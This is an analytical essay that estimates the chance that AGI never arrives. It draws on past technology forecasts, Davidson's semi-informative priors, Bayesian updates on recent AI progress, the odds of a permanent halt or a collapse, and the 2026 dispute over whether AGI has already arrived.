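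The study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein may also have been biased, because critics may have been less likely to remember a writer as great if his imagined future soon looked silly. The scorers did handle one problem of criteria well. According to Cold Takes, the blog that published the results, they separated predictions about what a technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

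Separating them matters because forecasters seem better at some kinds of prediction than at others. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives its author's impression that futurists have been fairly accurate about what would be feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting which inventions would make commercial sense. The author had read a lot of history but had not counted cases. If he is right, a single success rate for all three kinds of prediction would make forecasts of what people can eventually build look less reliable than they are.

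A reference class also has to be large. To estimate a true share of 10% to within about three percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 400 randomly chosen technologies whose outcomes are known. The lists from the 1960s contain hundreds of items, but the outcomes of many are not yet settled.

### Can a forecaster choose a class to suit?

Even a well-built list leaves a forecaster free to decide which kind of technology AGI resembles. The objection is that people decide how likely AGI is and then find a class that agrees with them. There is plenty of choice:

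| Reference class | Share counted as failures |
|---|---|
| Machines that match an ability of animals or people: flight, chess, translation | 0 of 3 |
| New ways to produce power: the reactor, fusion, cold fusion, perpetual motion | 3 of 4 |
| All 13 cases, with wide use as the criterion | 8 of 13 |
| Commercial innovations, by the rate that CNRS News quotes | 70–90% |

Commercial innovations are a bad reference class for predicting whether anyone will ever build a given machine, because their failure rate includes products that worked but did not sell, such as the plastic bicycle. The figure of 0 failures in 3 cases is no better, because whoever grouped those cases already knew that all three had succeeded.

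The objection is strongest against a forecaster who uses a single class and chooses it after seeing the cases. A more careful forecaster would state the membership rule in advance and apply it to technologies that nobody had in mind when writing it. A rule that separates computing from other fields does well on this test, because the same split appeared in Kahn and Wiener's list. Nobody has run this test on a rule based on existence proofs.

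The forecaster can also use several reference classes and report the result from each, as Tom Davidson did for AGI. If one gives a 2% chance of "never" and another gives 30%, averaging them to 16% makes sense only if there is a reason to trust them equally. Otherwise, the forecaster should report both numbers and explain which resemblance each depends on. Reporting both won't settle an argument between someone who thinks AGI is like machine translation and someone who thinks it is like fusion, but it lets them see that they disagree about which comparison fits.

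## What the record suggests for AGI

A forecaster who thinks AGI is like machine translation and one who thinks it is like fusion can work through the same steps to find where they disagree. AGI here means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and it arrives when somebody demonstrates one, whether or not anyone sells it. This section assumes that nobody had done this by December 2026, although some executives say that OpenAI had.

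### From all forecasts to goals like AGI

If a demonstration counts as arrival, 13 of the 31 items from Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list (42%) have still not arrived. The share that will never arrive is therefore at most 42%, and it could be zero, because no physical law or theorem rules out any of the 13. Japanese panels also found 42% of their 1971 topics unrealised after 25 years.

AGI differs from most of those 13 items because many people want it and have worked on it for decades. Hardly anyone has tried to build undersea colonies or programme dreams. It is fairer to compare AGI with items that had strong demand and sustained effort. Three of the 13 clearly qualify: cheap missile defence, weather control and drugs that improve memory. Deep-sea mining and controlled sleep are borderline. If all 15 items now in routine use also qualify, 3 of 18 (17%) have yet to arrive, or 5 of 20 (25%) with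 the borderline cases.

This count probably includes too many successes, since strong demand is easier to recognise after a product has sold. If only ten of the 15 successes qualified, 3 of 13 technologies (23%) would not yet have arrived.

AGI also has an existence proof, the brain, but limiting the count to technologies with one would leave too few items. Of the three waiting items, only memory drugs have anything similar, because some people remember far more than others. Among the well-known cases, powered flight and machine translation had both an existence proof and strong demand, and both arrived. Two successes are too few to justify lowering the share still waiting to 0%, so it stays at 17% to 25%.

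Nobody knows how many of the waiting items will never arrive. If between a quarter and three quarters of them never do, the overall share of "never" is between 4% (a quarter of 17%) and 19% (three quarters of 25%), with 10% as a middle value. This estimates the chance that a goal like AGI proves too hard for people who want it and keep trying. It leaves out the chance that people stop trying or that a disaster stops them.

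### What seventy years of waiting adds

The 10% applies to a technology that somebody has only just predicted. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, and every year without it makes "never" more likely. Let p be the probability of "never" at the start, and S the probability that AGI would still be missing today if it is going to arrive eventually. The probability of "never" is now

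p / (p + (1 − p)S)

If p is 10% and S is 50%, this gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%.

The difficulty is choosing S, which depends on how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, proposed a way to estimate this from the history of other technologies. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

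Davidson treated each year as a trial that might have produced AGI. After n failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures, that gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year and a 91% chance within its first ten.

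Davidson replaced the 50% starting chance with a much lower one, 1/N, so the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). To choose N, he looked at four reference classes. His summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the probabilities of AGI he drew from each.

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
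| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that researchers are working on | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

All four reference classes have weaknesses. For ambitious but feasible technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and he tried to allow for having picked successes. This class also excludes anything that turned out to be impossible, so it can't be used to estimate how often a predicted technology never arrives. He found only two transformative developments, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

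He settled on a starting chance of about 1/300 a year, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years raised the estimate, because both were growing fast. His overall estimates were about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the median date after 2100. It also mistakenly gives the starting chance as 4%, which is the result for 2036.

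Under Davidson's rule, the chance that AGI is still missing after n years is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). With N at 300, this is 50% after 299 years, 23% after 1,000 and 3% after 10,000. The chance falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, and someone planning for the next century would find it hard to distinguish this from a real chance that AGI never arrives. But because it does fall towards zero, the rule gives no probability to "never". Davidson therefore added the possibility that AGI is impossible separately, with a starting weight of 10%, or 20% in his most cautious version. He chose both figures by intuition.

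By the end of 2026, 70 yearly trials had passed without AGI. With N at 300, S is 299/369, or 81%, and a 10% probability that AGI never arrives rises only to 12%. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Treating that share as a probability is crude, but it suggests an S of about 40%. Somebody who shared Herbert Simon's optimism might have given AGI a 90% chance of arriving by now, which makes S 10%.

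| Chance that AGI would still be missing (S) | "Never", starting from 5% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (Davidson's starting chance of 1/300) | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 40% (1972 survey) | 12% | 22% | 38% |
| 10% (early optimist) | 34% | 53% | 71% |

The more confident someone was of early success, the more the wait should push them towards "never". The bottom row is hard to take seriously, because it is more likely that the early optimists misjudged the difficulty than that AGI is impossible. Similarly, Davidson preferred low starting chances partly because high ones produced implausibly large shifts towards "impossible".

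Kahn and Wiener's list seems to support a bigger update. If half of the three strongly wanted items that still haven't arrived never will, then an item that hasn't arrived after 59 years has a 50% chance of never arriving. But Kahn and Wiener thought nearly all their items were very likely to arrive by 2000, while many researchers in 1972 already expected human-level AI to take much longer. A long wait is therefore less surprising for AGI, and 12% to 22% is a fairer estimate of the chance that it never arrives. If AGI was an ordinary item on such a list, 50% would be the better estimate.

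### What recent progress takes away

Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were, so another five years without AGI could only lower his forecast. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. A forecaster also has to count the progress in those years, when AI systems went from failing most of François Chollet's visual puzzles to proving famous mathematical conjectures.

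Bayes' rule also shows how much progress should lower the probability of "never", just as it showed how much LK-99's failure should raise it. Suppose the progress of 2025 and 2026 was five times as likely if AGI is coming as if AGI will always be too hard. The odds of "never" then fall to a fifth of what they were.

| How much likelier the progress is if AGI is coming | "Never", starting from 12% | Starting from 18% | Starting from 50% |
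|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 6% | 10% | 33% |
| Five times | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| Ten times | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Let S be the chance that AGI would not have arrived by now if it were eventually coming. If S is 50%, the wait since 1956 doubles the odds of "never", which raises its probability from 10% to about 18%. Progress that is twice as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not would bring the probability back to 10%.

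The evidence covers a much wider range of tasks than earlier successes did. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* how he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a tiny USB keyboard with lights. The model worked out how to control it from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six playable games for it on the first attempt. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. In mathematics, Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week of its release, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

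There are also reasons not to set the ratio at 100. The founders of AI thought great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence, and it did not. If AI is going to stall just short of the full human range, its progress beforehand may look much like progress towards AGI. Progress has also been uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197*, published in December, that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), but he is forecasting the success of his own products. A ratio between two and ten seems defensible, with five as a middle estimate.

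Investment is another reason to assign a low probability to AGI never arriving. A permanent obstacle would have to block every method tried by a growing number of people. Davidson found that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, against 4% in a typical field, and that the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. But investors follow progress, so treating investment and progress as fully independent evidence would count some of the same evidence twice. Investors can also withdraw, as governments did after 1973.

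### Halts, disasters and a moving target

Progress makes it less likely that AGI is too hard to build, but it may make people more likely to decide against building it, because fast progress frightens them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing the development of the most advanced AI, in which he sets out what legislation should contain.

Slowing or pausing a technology is different from stopping it permanently, though. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science reported, but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. People have declined some technologies for decades for reasons of safety or ethics. But if worldwide bans each had a 10% chance of breaking down per decade, about 35% would survive a century and 4% would survive three centuries. A permanent ban needs enforcement that gets stronger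 over time, for example by a stable world government that wants to keep the ban.

If there is a 20% chance that governments impose a strict worldwide halt before AGI exists, and a 10% chance that such a halt never ends, this adds 2 percentage points to the probability that AGI never arrives. If a halt is only half as likely, the increase is 1 point. If there is a 25% chance of a halt and a 20% chance that it never ends, the increase is 5 points.

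A collapse of civilisation could also prevent AGI. We can't estimate this chance from old forecasts, because nobody would have scored them if civilisation had collapsed. The collapse would have to come before AGI, and the survivors would have to never rebuild an industry that can make advanced computers. A 10% chance of a collapse before AGI, with a one-in-five chance that the survivors never recover, adds another 2 percentage points to the chance that AGI never arrives. Any figure between 1 and 5 points would be as easy to defend.

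A vague target can also make "never" more likely. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American, notes in its standfirst that the meaning of AGI "has slipped" since it was a technical term. If people raise the standard each time a machine meets it, they may never agree that AGI has arrived. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down a criterion and keeping it, so the shifting standard adds nothing to the probability of "never" under a fixed definition. It matters a good deal, though, in a forecast of whether people will agree that AGI has arrived.

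### A range, and the panel of 2026

Adding the three causes gives a range.

| Why AGI might never arrive | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard, although people keep trying | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| People stop for good | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Civilisation collapses first and does not recover | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 3% | 8% | 20% |

The top row comes from the progress table. The low figure starts from 12%, with the progress ten times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. The high figure starts from 18%, with the progress only twice as likely. The three causes probably don't all deserve their highest values, so 20% is a generous upper end.

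The historical record supplies only the starting range of 4% to 19%, and the judgement about recent progress changes the result more than the choice of items did. No list of old forecasts covers a permanent halt or collapse of this kind. A forecaster who distrusts the evidence of progress and thinks AGI was an ordinary item on Kahn and Wiener's list would give "too hard" alone a probability of a third or more.

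As an outside check, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 20% chance of no agreement on AGI before 2100. That 20% has to cover the chances that AGI never arrives, that it arrives later, and that it exists but the panel cannot agree on it. If "never" is 8%, the remaining 12 points cover the other two. If "never" is 20%, nothing is left for a late arrival, which would be odd for a technology that has been late for 70 years. So on the median expert's view, the probability of "never" is probably well below the top of the range.

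The panel also shows how much forecasts can change when they take today's systems into account. Davidson's method gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, while the panel's median expert gave 80%. The forecasters and their definitions of AGI also differ, but the panel's definition is not obviously easier to meet. It requires a system to be on sale but allows it to cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas Davidson's requires a system to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no more than the cost of a person.

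### Has AGI already arrived?

If AGI already exists, it cannot be a technology that never arrives. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he said he believed the model met the bar for AGI and that people might later decide AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with Astra. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived.

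A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold for AGI. Gary Marcus made the same objection, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). He accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but saw no evidence that it had the general abilities that conventional definitions require.

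Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. If a competent employee would complete most of these tasks, it is hard to argue that Astra meets the charter's definition. But without human scores on the same tests, these results can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

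Mollick defined AGI before he judged Claude Fable 5.2. He would call a system AGI if it could match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He acknowledged that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

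The argument restarted in November with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Elon Musk said it showed superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots that could come close to what an eight-year-old can do. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's examples are physical, so they are evidence against the claim that machines can do any job, but not against the claim that they can do any intellectual work.

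The same reasoning about "never" gives a different answer for each criterion. All figures except 0% and 8% are rough adjustments to the middle estimate.

| Arrival criterion | Position in December 2026 | Probability of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's and Huang's own judgement, with no stated test | Arrived | 0% |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" | About 1% |
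| A demonstrated machine that does roughly the full range of intellectual work | Disputed; assumed to be still waiting | 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: also on sale, at a limited cost | Still waiting, according to its panel | About 10% |
| The 2023 survey: every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Still waiting | Above 10% |

To prevent AGI by Mollick's criterion, a halt or disaster would have to come within the next few years, and very little technical difficulty remains. The institute's criterion adds the chance that governments or companies keep a working machine off the market for good. The 2023 survey covered only what somebody could build, but it included nursing and plumbing, so a forecaster using its criterion would add their own estimate of the chance that robots never become good and cheap enough.
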